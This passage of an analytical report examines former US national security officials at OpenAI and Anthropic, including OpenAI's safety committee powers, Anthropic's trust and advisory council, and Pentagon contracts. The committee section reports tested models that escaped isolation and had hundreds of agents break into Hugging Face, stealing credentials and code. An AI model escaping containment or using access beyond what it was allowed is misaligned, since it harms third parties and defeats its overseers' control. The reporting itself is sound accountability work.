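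The other error affects the order of events. Burke dates OpenAI's partnership with Anduril to June 2025, the month of OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon agreement and just before Larson arrived from Anduril, which makes the partnership and Larson's move look like parts of one plan. Rogelberg dates the partnership to 2024, which would mean the companies had already been partners for at least six months when OpenAI hired him. Arguing that hires led to contracts, or the reverse, requires dates that are accurate to within a few months.

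### Recounting OpenAI's 22

The Revolving Door Project's newsletter names four of the 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, and at least two of them, Mulligan and Sasha Baker, are national security veterans. Baker ran strategic planning at the NSC before her senior Pentagon posts, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*.

Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz are harder to classify. They count if the test is their previous work, but probably not if it is the work the lab hired them to do. Both came from the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories, where Schwartz led the national security division. Earlier, Dwyer had been a senior aide to the Pentagon's research chief, and Schwartz had advised the defense secretary's office on terrorism and South Asia. OpenAI hired them to work on data centers and infrastructure, Burke reports. Dwyer later coordinated the company's policy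 positions as head of policy operations, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025).

Public biographies show that several people the newsletter doesn't name also fit the tracker's stated criteria. Caroline Zier was deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary and is now deputy lead for national security policy at OpenAI, according to LCWINS's *Caroline Zier*. She fits the criteria as clearly as Baker does. Larson, Nakasone and Alexis Bonnell also served during the Biden years. Bonnell was the first chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and DefenseScoop's *Former AFRL CIO, director of digital capabilities joins OpenAI* reports her move to the company. Whether these three belong among the 22 depends on how the group treats officials who weren't political appointees. Its method seems to allow them, but its introduction refers to "senior level Democrats."

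Lane Dilg does not meet the narrower test. She advised the leadership of the Energy Department and the National Economic Council and now runs infrastructure policy and partnerships at OpenAI, according to IEEE PES's *Lane Dilg*.

The strictest count therefore includes two people, Mulligan and Sasha Baker. Adding Zier makes three, and adding Larson, Nakasone and Bonnell makes six. Dwyer, Schwartz, Tarini and a former national security adviser at the Justice Department, whom Burke mentions, bring the total to ten. The count covers only people identified in the newsletter, Burke's article and public biographies, so the true number could be higher. Even so, 22 is a poor measure of how many national security veterans work at OpenAI.

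It is also too narrow, because the definition used here isn't limited to any party or administration. Counting people from any administration adds Driscoll, Makanju, LaRossa and Mahairas, which brings the total to ten fairly clear cases and four arguable ones. That total of 14 happens to match Burke's, but five of the people are different.

The seniority test can also exclude people with relevant experience. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who founded a security company, joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. He doesn't count because he held no senior government post, but his experience may be more useful for keeping spies out of a lab than that of a former Pentagon policy official.

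## Former officials on boards, trusts and advisory councils

Paul Nakasone sits on an OpenAI committee that can hold back a new model, while James Baker can only try to persuade Anthropic's executives, though each counts as one hire. Titles are a poor guide to this difference in power, because "board," "trust" and "council" all sound important. The power of each body depends on who chooses its members, what they get to see and what they can stop.

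| Body or role | Former officials | Who chooses them | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Paul Nakasone | The nonprofit's board | Briefings on safety tests, reports on released models | The release of a model |
| OpenAI's company board | Paul Nakasone | The nonprofit's board | The company's business | Company decisions, if enough directors agree |
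| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Richard Fontaine | Existing trustees, who consult Anthropic | Not specified | Nothing directly, but trustees select company directors |
| Anthropic's advisory council | Eleven members, including Fontaine | Anthropic | What Anthropic shares | Nothing |
| Individual advisers | James Baker (Anthropic), Dan Driscoll (OpenAI) | The company | What the company shares | Nothing |

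OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented, largely because two state attorneys general made the company put them in writing.

### Will Hurd and the military ban

Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who later represented Texas in Congress, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and served while the company still banned military use of its models. He has since left the board, though LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their affiliations, lists him alongside more recent directors.

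OpenAI removed the ban from its website in early 2024, as Responsible Statecraft reported, at least two years after Hurd joined. So a lab can appoint an intelligence veteran to its board without taking up military work. Hurd may have supported the ban or tried and failed to change it, or the board may never have discussed it.

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, months after the company ended its ban on military use. OpenAI was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools by then, so his appointment can't have started its military work, although it could have helped that work grow.

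### Why OpenAI wanted Nakasone

In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as the reason for appointing Nakasone. The company said it needed to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data against increasingly sophisticated attacks. It also hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention government sales.

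This explanation is believable, because OpenAI was evidently looking for security specialists at the time. Two weeks earlier, when it set up the committee that Nakasone would join, OpenAI (2024) had named two other former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, as outside experts who would support the committee's work. But a general who has just retired from running the NSA also gives a company credibility in Washington, and OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew that.

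Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*. He praised Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and competition with China. The last two have little to do with guarding a supercomputer, but a director brings all his knowledge to a board, whatever reason the company gives for choosing him.

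Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, called OpenAI's appointment of a former NSA director to its board "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth." He saw only one possible reason for the appointment and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director on its board*).

Snowden did not explain how the betrayal would work. Directors don't normally handle users' data, and US intelligence agencies have legal ways to demand data from a company whoever sits on its board. The programs Snowden exposed also predate Nakasone's time as NSA director, which began in 2018. Still, people tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and any cooperation with the NSA would probably be secret, so the charge is hard to prove or dismiss completely.

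OpenAI's usage policies prohibited communications surveillance, but Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that opposes a militarized foreign policy, argued that appointing Nakasone, a former NSA director, suggested the rule might not hold. It also saw the appointment as another example of the revolving door between government and industry. Both criticisms were based on Nakasone's earlier career rather than his conduct at OpenAI, which he had only just joined.

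On joining OpenAI, Nakasone said in general terms that its mission fitted his values and his experience in public service, and that he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. Since leaving government, he has founded Vanderbilt University's Institute for National Defense and Global Security. He says he wants "policymakers who can code, and coders who understand policy," according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

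### How the committee got the power to stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of security and alignment science.

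At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was helping to review safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive, and he would then consider the committee's recommendations as a director.

Nakasone joined in June. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, joined in August. Altman was still a member then, according to OpenAI's announcement of Kolter's appointment.

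When the committee finished its review in September, Kolter became its chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, and Altman, Taylor and the employees left. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had previously made recommendations, could now delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new procedure. Company leaders brief the committee on the results of safety evaluations before a major release, and the committee receives reports on how OpenAI is monitoring the model afterward. The committee also approves the framework that sets the criteria for a launch. The wording left some doubt about who could delay a release, because the committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board," which still included Altman.

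### The 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware removed much of that doubt in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized. The original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which can raise money from investors more easily than the old structure allowed. Both attorneys general reviewed the plan for about a year and agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

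The committee stayed with the foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

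On safety and security questions, both members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter had to stay off the company's board so that he would be more independent of it. He can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get, but he has no vote. Nakasone serves on the boards of both the company and the foundation, so he helps govern the company and also oversees it. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but the two boards have nearly the same members.

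Nakasone was still on both boards and on the committee in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. He then had one of eight votes on the foundation's board and one of four on the committee.

In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment met Delaware's requirement that the foundation have a second director without a company vote within a year.

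Before Christiano joined, the committee's members were a machine learning professor (Kolter), a technology executive, a lawyer and a general (Nakasone). In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee would have to consider the theft of model weights and AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text online. Nakasone should have plenty to contribute on both. Kolter also listed bioweapons and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health, where a career in military cyber operations is less useful.

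### Whether the committee has used its power

In the same November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He said its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company and Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who regard OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public.

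The committee has twice used its power to delay models. Its members may have agreed easily both times, or one of them may have had to persuade the others. Kolter didn't say in his testimony which models were delayed or for how long, and he didn't connect any decision to Nakasone. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays it asked for were easy to accept.

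The committee also depends on the company for information, which matters in incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

On June 27, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

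The power to block a release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during internal testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models and can require new safeguards, so it had the authority to step in if it knew enough. Nakasone, with his background in cyber operations, would have been an obvious person to ask how well the company isolated its tests.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee with its oversight. The members are part-time directors who can ask executives for more information, but without their own staff they may not know what to ask for. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the break-in, which at least gives it a reason to look beyond the usual briefings.

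People inside OpenAI see the committee as somewhere to take a complaint. When the company fired safety and alignment employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other oversight groups.

### Richard Fontaine and Anthropic's trust

Richard Fontaine is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce the risks. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, where he advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

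The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees have no financial stake in the company. This makes them more clearly separate from investors than the members of OpenAI's overlapping boards are. But a trustee who disliked a particular model or contract would have no obvious way to stop it. Trustees can influence such decisions by giving advice or by choosing directors who share their outlook, though choosing directors could take years to have an effect.

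Anthropic gave geopolitical reasons for choosing Fontaine. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that democratic nations had to stay ahead in responsible AI development and that Fontaine would help with decisions that would shape "the global balance of power." OpenAI, by contrast, had presented Nakasone mainly as someone who could help protect its systems from attack.

Fontaine also belongs to a second Anthropic body, which helps the company find uses for its models in government. This doesn't conflict with the rule against a financial stake, but it means he helps choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's management while also helping that management expand its national security work.

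### The advisory council

Anthropic announced this second body, the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, on August 27, 2025. Its first task is to help the company identify and develop "high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Members are also supposed to strengthen Anthropic's partnerships with government and support industry standards for responsible use. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* describes the council's role and lists its members.

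| Member | Background | Most relevant former post |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Congress | Senator on the Intelligence Committee |
| Jon Tester | Congress | Senator who chaired the defense appropriations subcommittee |
| Josh Hodges | Congressional staff, NSC | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Mike Kuiken | Congressional staff | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer |
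| David Cohen | Intelligence, Treasury | Deputy director of the CIA |
| Dave Luber | Intelligence, Cyber Command | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA |
| Christopher Fonzone | Intelligence, Justice Department | General counsel to the director of national intelligence |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Nuclear weapons | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Jill Hruby | Nuclear weapons | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration |
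| Patrick Shanahan | Pentagon, Boeing | Acting secretary of defense |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy | NSC and State Department official |

The members' careers closely match the government agencies that buy AI. Cohen knows the CIA, and Luber knows the NSA and Cyber Command. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby each ran the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, and Hruby earlier directed the Sandia laboratory. Shanahan understands how the Pentagon buys equipment and spent over three decades at Boeing, a Pentagon supplier. Tester's subcommittee oversaw about $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending.

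This group is well suited to advise on which agencies might want Claude and what could get in the way. Its expertise in how the models work or fail is less obvious. Hruby has a research background and Luber spent 38 years in government focused on cybersecurity, but nobody in the group is an AI researcher. Anthropic already has many AI researchers, so their absence here may be deliberate.

The council is only advisory. Its published remit gives members no vote, no right to see particular information and no way to block a contract. It also doesn't require Anthropic to consult them before a major decision or to publish their recommendations.

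In early 2026 Anthropic's executives refused to let the government use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's role in defense work. The company held to its refusal even though its advisers included a former acting defense secretary and a former CIA deputy director. This is some evidence against the idea that a lab with such advisers will give the Pentagon whatever it wants, but it doesn't show whether the advisers supported the refusal, argued against it or had no part in the decision.

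### James Baker

James Baker, Anthropic's strategist-in-residence, has no seat on any of these bodies. His last Pentagon job, at the Office of Net Assessment, also carried little formal power, since the office did not command troops or buy weapons. It produced studies for defense secretaries and their advisers, and its influence depended on whether they read them.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall founded in 1973, forecast that information technology would make war faster and weapons more precise. Defense One credits its work with leading the Pentagon to rethink the structure of its forces. A 2016 study under James Baker, Marshall's successor, described a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI that would make warfare cheaper and reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets. Ukraine has since used drones to destroy costly Russian ships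 and air defenses.

An adviser's position can also be insecure. The Pentagon closed the office in March 2025 and brought back a smaller version in October. Anthropic could end Baker's role at least as easily, and OpenAI could do the same with the advisory post it created for Driscoll.

Baker worked as a Pentagon strategist, but his interests are broader than defense. He told Defense One that people weren't thinking enough about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than their creators expect. He thinks the greatest risk is that today's institutions won't survive the change, and he called it a problem that would last for decades. Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a similar possibility when he joined OpenAI's foundation board, but his main fear is that people will lose control of the AI.

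### What outsiders can verify

The membership of these bodies and many of their formal powers are public, but it is much harder to find out what any one member has changed.

It is unclear whether Nakasone pushed for the security measures that OpenAI announced after the committee's 2024 review or simply agreed with colleagues who did. The measures included tighter internal limits on access to information, more staff for OpenAI's round-the-clock security teams and a possible center where AI companies could share information about threats. As a former NSA director, Nakasone might well have proposed all three, but OpenAI's head of security was also on the committee during the review, Joyce was advising the company, and OpenAI described some of the measures as work already under way.

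As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell exactly what counts as a "safety and security" decision.

The definition matters for military work. Putting a model on a classified network could count as a deployment with safety risks, in which case the committee would have a right to approve it and its members would have to ignore the money involved. If OpenAI treats a Pentagon contract as ordinary business, the committee might have no formal say. Nakasone could then take part only as a company director, and directors may consider shareholders' interests in such decisions.

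Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a co-author of the Not For Private Gain report, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could have no practical effect. Calvin is a committed critic, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its dispute with Musk. But Christiano (2026), a member of the committee, set a similar standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

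That standard works better for companies than for individual directors, whose arguments in board meetings are usually private. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in that report whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. An answer would show whether the committee had a formal chance to object, though not what Nakasone thought of the contract.

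## How former Pentagon officials run the labs' government business

Selling to the government is better documented than serving on a board. The records include contracts, payments and job advertisements, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security business, has talked about the work at length in public.

Mulligan was the first person Barack Obama hired for his Senate campaign, and her first task was to buy the domain name barackobama.com, according to her Aspen Security Forum biography. She then spent nearly 20 years in government, ending in the Army Secretary's office. On a July 2025 panel, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), she said she believed nobody at OpenAI had any national security background when she joined, except perhaps Anna Makanju.

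Katrina Mulligan left government because she had become convinced that AI companies would make the decade's most important national security decisions, as she explained in UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026). On a given day she might design guardrails for the use of OpenAI's models, structure an agreement with the Pentagon or negotiate its terms. Her role in both setting limits on the models' use and selling the models probably speeds up negotiations, but it also gives her a reason to prefer limits the customer will accept.

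### Finding a use

When the Pentagon buys a weapon, it usually works out what it needs and then asks industry to supply it. Mulligan told the Aspen audience that this doesn't work for AI, because the government doesn't yet know what it needs AI to do and the labs have a better idea.

Her team therefore began by demonstrating to officials how the models could help with developing drones, analyzing satellite images and maps, and doing the more tedious parts of a cybersecurity analyst's job. A good demonstration gets an official thinking about a problem in their own office, and a former official is better able to guess which problem that will be.

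Mulligan suggested using AI first in the military health system, including for research on traumatic brain injury. She advised against starting on the battlefield, where mistakes have the worst consequences and the models need more testing. When the moderator asked whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit, she said it absolutely could, and that some of the most transformational uses would be "the boring back office things."

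She favors examples from Army contracting. In a talk summarized by the AI Accelerator Institute, a company that runs AI conferences, she described automating 500 hours of manual work on each of 250,000 contracts a year. That comes to 125 million hours, or the labor of 62,500 full-time employees working 2,000 hours a year.

The inputs are more questionable than the arithmetic. Five hundred hours is a quarter of one person's working year, which is easy to believe for a big purchase but a lot for a routine order. If the true average were 50 hours, the total would be 12.5 million hours, or the work of about 6,250 employees, which would still be a large saving. The example also describes hours that automation could save, not hours the Army has saved, and it doesn't subtract the time people would spend checking the results.

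Mulligan concludes that small pilots are no longer enough. She wants agencies to give employees general tools while redesigning three to five core workflows from the top. She also wants mission owners, the people responsible for the work, to share control of these projects with the IT department. This is sensible, since an IT department can install a chatbot but can't change how the Army buys trucks. It also benefits OpenAI, because an agency that has rebuilt a workflow around a model will find it harder to stop paying for one.

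### Shaping the agreement

A contract has to be flexible if neither side knows exactly what the product will be. Tarun Chhabra, then Anthropic's head of national security, told the same Aspen audience that the Pentagon's initial contracts with the labs mainly paid for the labs' time and expertise. Mulligan credited the Pentagon with admitting what it didn't know.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that reporters obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Under these agreements, the Pentagon may brief the labs on its missions and the threats it faces, and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. In return, the labs advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises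 and forecast the risks of coming models. Later versions of the agreements added more deliverables, which the government redacted.

Under these terms, the labs help the Pentagon decide what it needs while also selling to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection is hard to answer unless the Pentagon has people who can challenge what the labs tell it. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had vetted the four labs' models before making the awards, a defense official didn't answer the question and instead said the awards would let the department use the companies' technology and talent.

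OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Strategic Delivery Lead, DoW CDAO* indicates how the company divides the work. Account directors handle the price and close the deal. The delivery lead helps to shape the deal, then answers for the contract's milestones and acceptance criteria, the tests the government uses to decide whether the work is done. Candidates need at least ten years' relevant experience and an active top-secret clearance, and may spend half their time traveling. The pay is $266,000 to $370,000 plus equity. Prior relationships with the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, are "beneficial but not required," so OpenAI values contacts but seems to value experience of running defense programs more.

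The labs also need someone to read every line of their government contracts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the final agreement left it out. The government's lawyer first told reporters that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the version Biddle described, so it remains unclear whether the company agreed to the language. A few words like these could change how a model responds to every military user, and a negotiator who had only sold office software might overlook them.

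### Accreditation and cleared engineers

OpenAI says the government versions of ChatGPT and its programming interface that it hosts itself have reached FedRAMP Moderate, the middle tier of the civilian security program. An agency that needs higher accreditation, either FedRAMP High or the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, can get OpenAI's models through Amazon's government cloud.

OpenAI has relied on partners from the start, and such partnerships can give a lab military users before it has a military contract of its own. In 2024 it teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that resells technology to agencies with little paperwork (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). That August, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

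The national laboratories wanted a more direct arrangement. Mulligan said at Aspen that OpenAI had placed its model weights on a classified government supercomputer, the first time it had let them leave its own infrastructure. She hoped the models would help scientists certify each year, without explosive tests, that the nuclear stockpile still works.

After a model is in place, engineers with clearances have to make it useful. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 2026 allows the company to send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Joseph Larson, who heads OpenAI's government business, has argued that the people building the models need this contact with military users too. In remarks reported by GovConWire, he said that you can't solve reliability problems in the abstract and that the government can't deploy the tools without feedback to their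 makers. He also said that federal acquisition policy still largely reflects how the government bought military equipment before the Second World War.

### Widening a pilot

Chhabra said that adoption moves fastest when a combatant commander starts using a model and orders the rest of the command to use it for particular missions. That gives the labs a reason to employ people who can get a meeting with a commander. Most Pentagon employees, though, will first use these models on a shared platform. In June 2026, OpenAI was planning to put ChatGPT on one such platform, GenAI.mil, the following month (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*).

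Low prices help as well. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would sell ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 each for a year (GSA, 2025). Anthropic signed a government-wide agreement the same month, covering all three branches (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's next deal, due to begin in October 2026 and run for 27 months, charges agencies only for what they use, at a 50% discount, with no platform fee or minimum order, according to GSA.

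Before a discount like that, a Treasury order for up to 3,000 ChatGPT licenses has a potential value of $3.35 million, according to HigherGov, or about $1,100 a license.

### OpenAI for Government

The Washington Times (2025) reported that by early June 2025 Mulligan was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. Two weeks later OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which Breaking Defense noted was not a formal business unit.

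It offers agencies OpenAI's most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support, information about what is coming next and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. At Aspen, Mulligan said the real transformation would come from models trained on government data for tasks with no commercial use. To advertise the more ordinary benefits, OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania, where state employees found that ChatGPT saved them about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks.

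OpenAI and the Pentagon described their first project under the new name differently. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data, and cyber defense. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced by HigherGov, referred to national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains." Both descriptions can be accurate, but OpenAI's did not mention warfighting.

Larson arrived in July 2025 to run the whole government business, including state, local and foreign customers (Wash100's *Joseph Larson*). He previously led Project Maven, the program that Google's employees had protested, and in June 2022 became the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare, according to CSIS. There he oversaw the creation of Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study of generative AI (Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*). He left in 2024 and became chief of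 staff at Anduril.

Larson helped set up the Pentagon's inquiry into its doubts about chatbots, and few people could know those doubts better. He is still a colonel and intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve (ExecutiveBiz). He can't take credit for the $200 million agreement that his former office signed with OpenAI. He left that office the year before the award and joined OpenAI a month after it.

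Gabrielle Tarini works on national security policy at OpenAI. By February 2026, Sasha Baker headed that work, while Mulligan led national security for the company's government business (Fortune, 2026). Tarini was an aide in a Pentagon office that deals with China and US allies in Asia. That experience is more useful for judging what a foreign government might do with AI than for getting a contract signed. Little about her daily duties is public, but people in such jobs typically advise on whether a proposed use fits the company's rules, so they can affect a sale without negotiating it.

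The government team also has to persuade its own company. Mulligan said at Aspen that OpenAI talked to national security officials before some releases because people like her and Chhabra insisted on it, and that this had not yet become routine. She also said that when she joined, she and her colleagues talked about risk almost all the time, but by mid-2025 they were talking much more about the danger of missing opportunities. She welcomed the shift, though someone more worried about the models might not.

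### Anthropic's team and Claude Gov

Anthropic got onto classified networks with less help from former Pentagon officials. Its partnership with Palantir and Amazon began before Chhabra joined.

When Anthropic won its own Pentagon agreement in July 2025, Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that its earliest federal deployments had begun more than a year before (Anthropic). Anthropic hired Steve Sloss from Palantir for its business with the intelligence agencies, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. Poulson also reports that the company had worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. If so, its intelligence work began before almost all of the hires that critics connect with it. Joel Meyer, the former Homeland Security official, runs Anthropic's business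 with civilian agencies.

The AI commentator Zvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that in early 2026 Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for classified work, was the only model on classified networks, while OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts but weren't ready. That is probably too sweeping, because GPT-4 had been available earlier through Microsoft and OpenAI's weights were on the national laboratories' supercomputer. But Claude was clearly ahead in day-to-day military use. Poulson writes that it supported Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military used for targeting in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

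Working through a partner can leave a company unaware of how the military uses its tools. An American airstrike on the first day of that war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. A company with its own engineers at the command might have been able to find out, though secrecy rules could still have kept the answer from its chief executive.

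### Headline values and money committed

The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to each lab when it awarded the four agreements of 2025, though headlines put each agreement at $200 million.

| Agreement | Announced ceiling | Obligated | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Pentagon AI office | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, Pentagon AI office | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
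| Google, Pentagon AI office | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2025 |
| xAI, Pentagon AI office | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | October 2025 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from HigherGov, and Google's come from EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports that the remaining award went to a company called AIQ Phase. This must be xAI's award, since only four labs received these agreements and the other three appear under their own names. The Pentagon announced $800 million across the four awards and committed about $8 million, or 1%.

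OpenAI's record had changed little since the award by March 31, 2026. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the obligated sum had risen by one dollar. The record lists the potential value as $1,999,999, so the $200 million figure appears only in the Pentagon's announcement. By the end of that March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had amended the agreement to cover classified networks. The Pentagon may be paying for that work through a channel the public can't see, or it may not have paid much yet.

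Poulson pointed out that Cyber Command's award is 75% larger than the sum obligated under OpenAI's better-known agreement. Hardly anyone noticed the award, and he thinks this is partly because of the reporting rules. Other transaction agreements don't appear on USAspending, the government's main public spending site, and since early 2026 people have needed a login to look them up on the government's procurement site.

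### Did OpenAI need the money?

Jacobin reprinted Burke's investigation under the headline *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, which suggested that OpenAI turned to former officials because it loses a lot of money and they know how to get funding from the Pentagon's large budget.

The sums are too small for that compared with OpenAI's revenue. In June 2025 OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, Breaking Defense reported. By the end of November 2026 its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

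| Pentagon agreement | Share of revenue, mid-2025 | Share of revenue, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million ceiling | 2% | 0.4% |
| $2 million obligated | 0.02% | 0.004% |

These percentages overstate the case for the theory, because they compare the whole agreement's ceiling with a single year's revenue. Spread over the two years the agreement now covers, the ceiling would be 1% of the 2025 figure and 0.2% of the later one per year.

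OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, the full $200 million would cover less than two days of losses, and the $2 million would cover about 24 minutes.

Public records omit classified contracts and may not show OpenAI's share of deals held by other companies. Lazzaro cites a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI in 2024, worth $4 million to $60 million each, none of which named OpenAI. But even if OpenAI's defense income were 100 times the $5.5 million obligated in its two known military agreements, it would be only about 1% of the company's revenue in late 2026.

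Anthropic's growth is also evidence against a need for Pentagon money. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites. During that period, the company was fighting with the Pentagon and losing government work.

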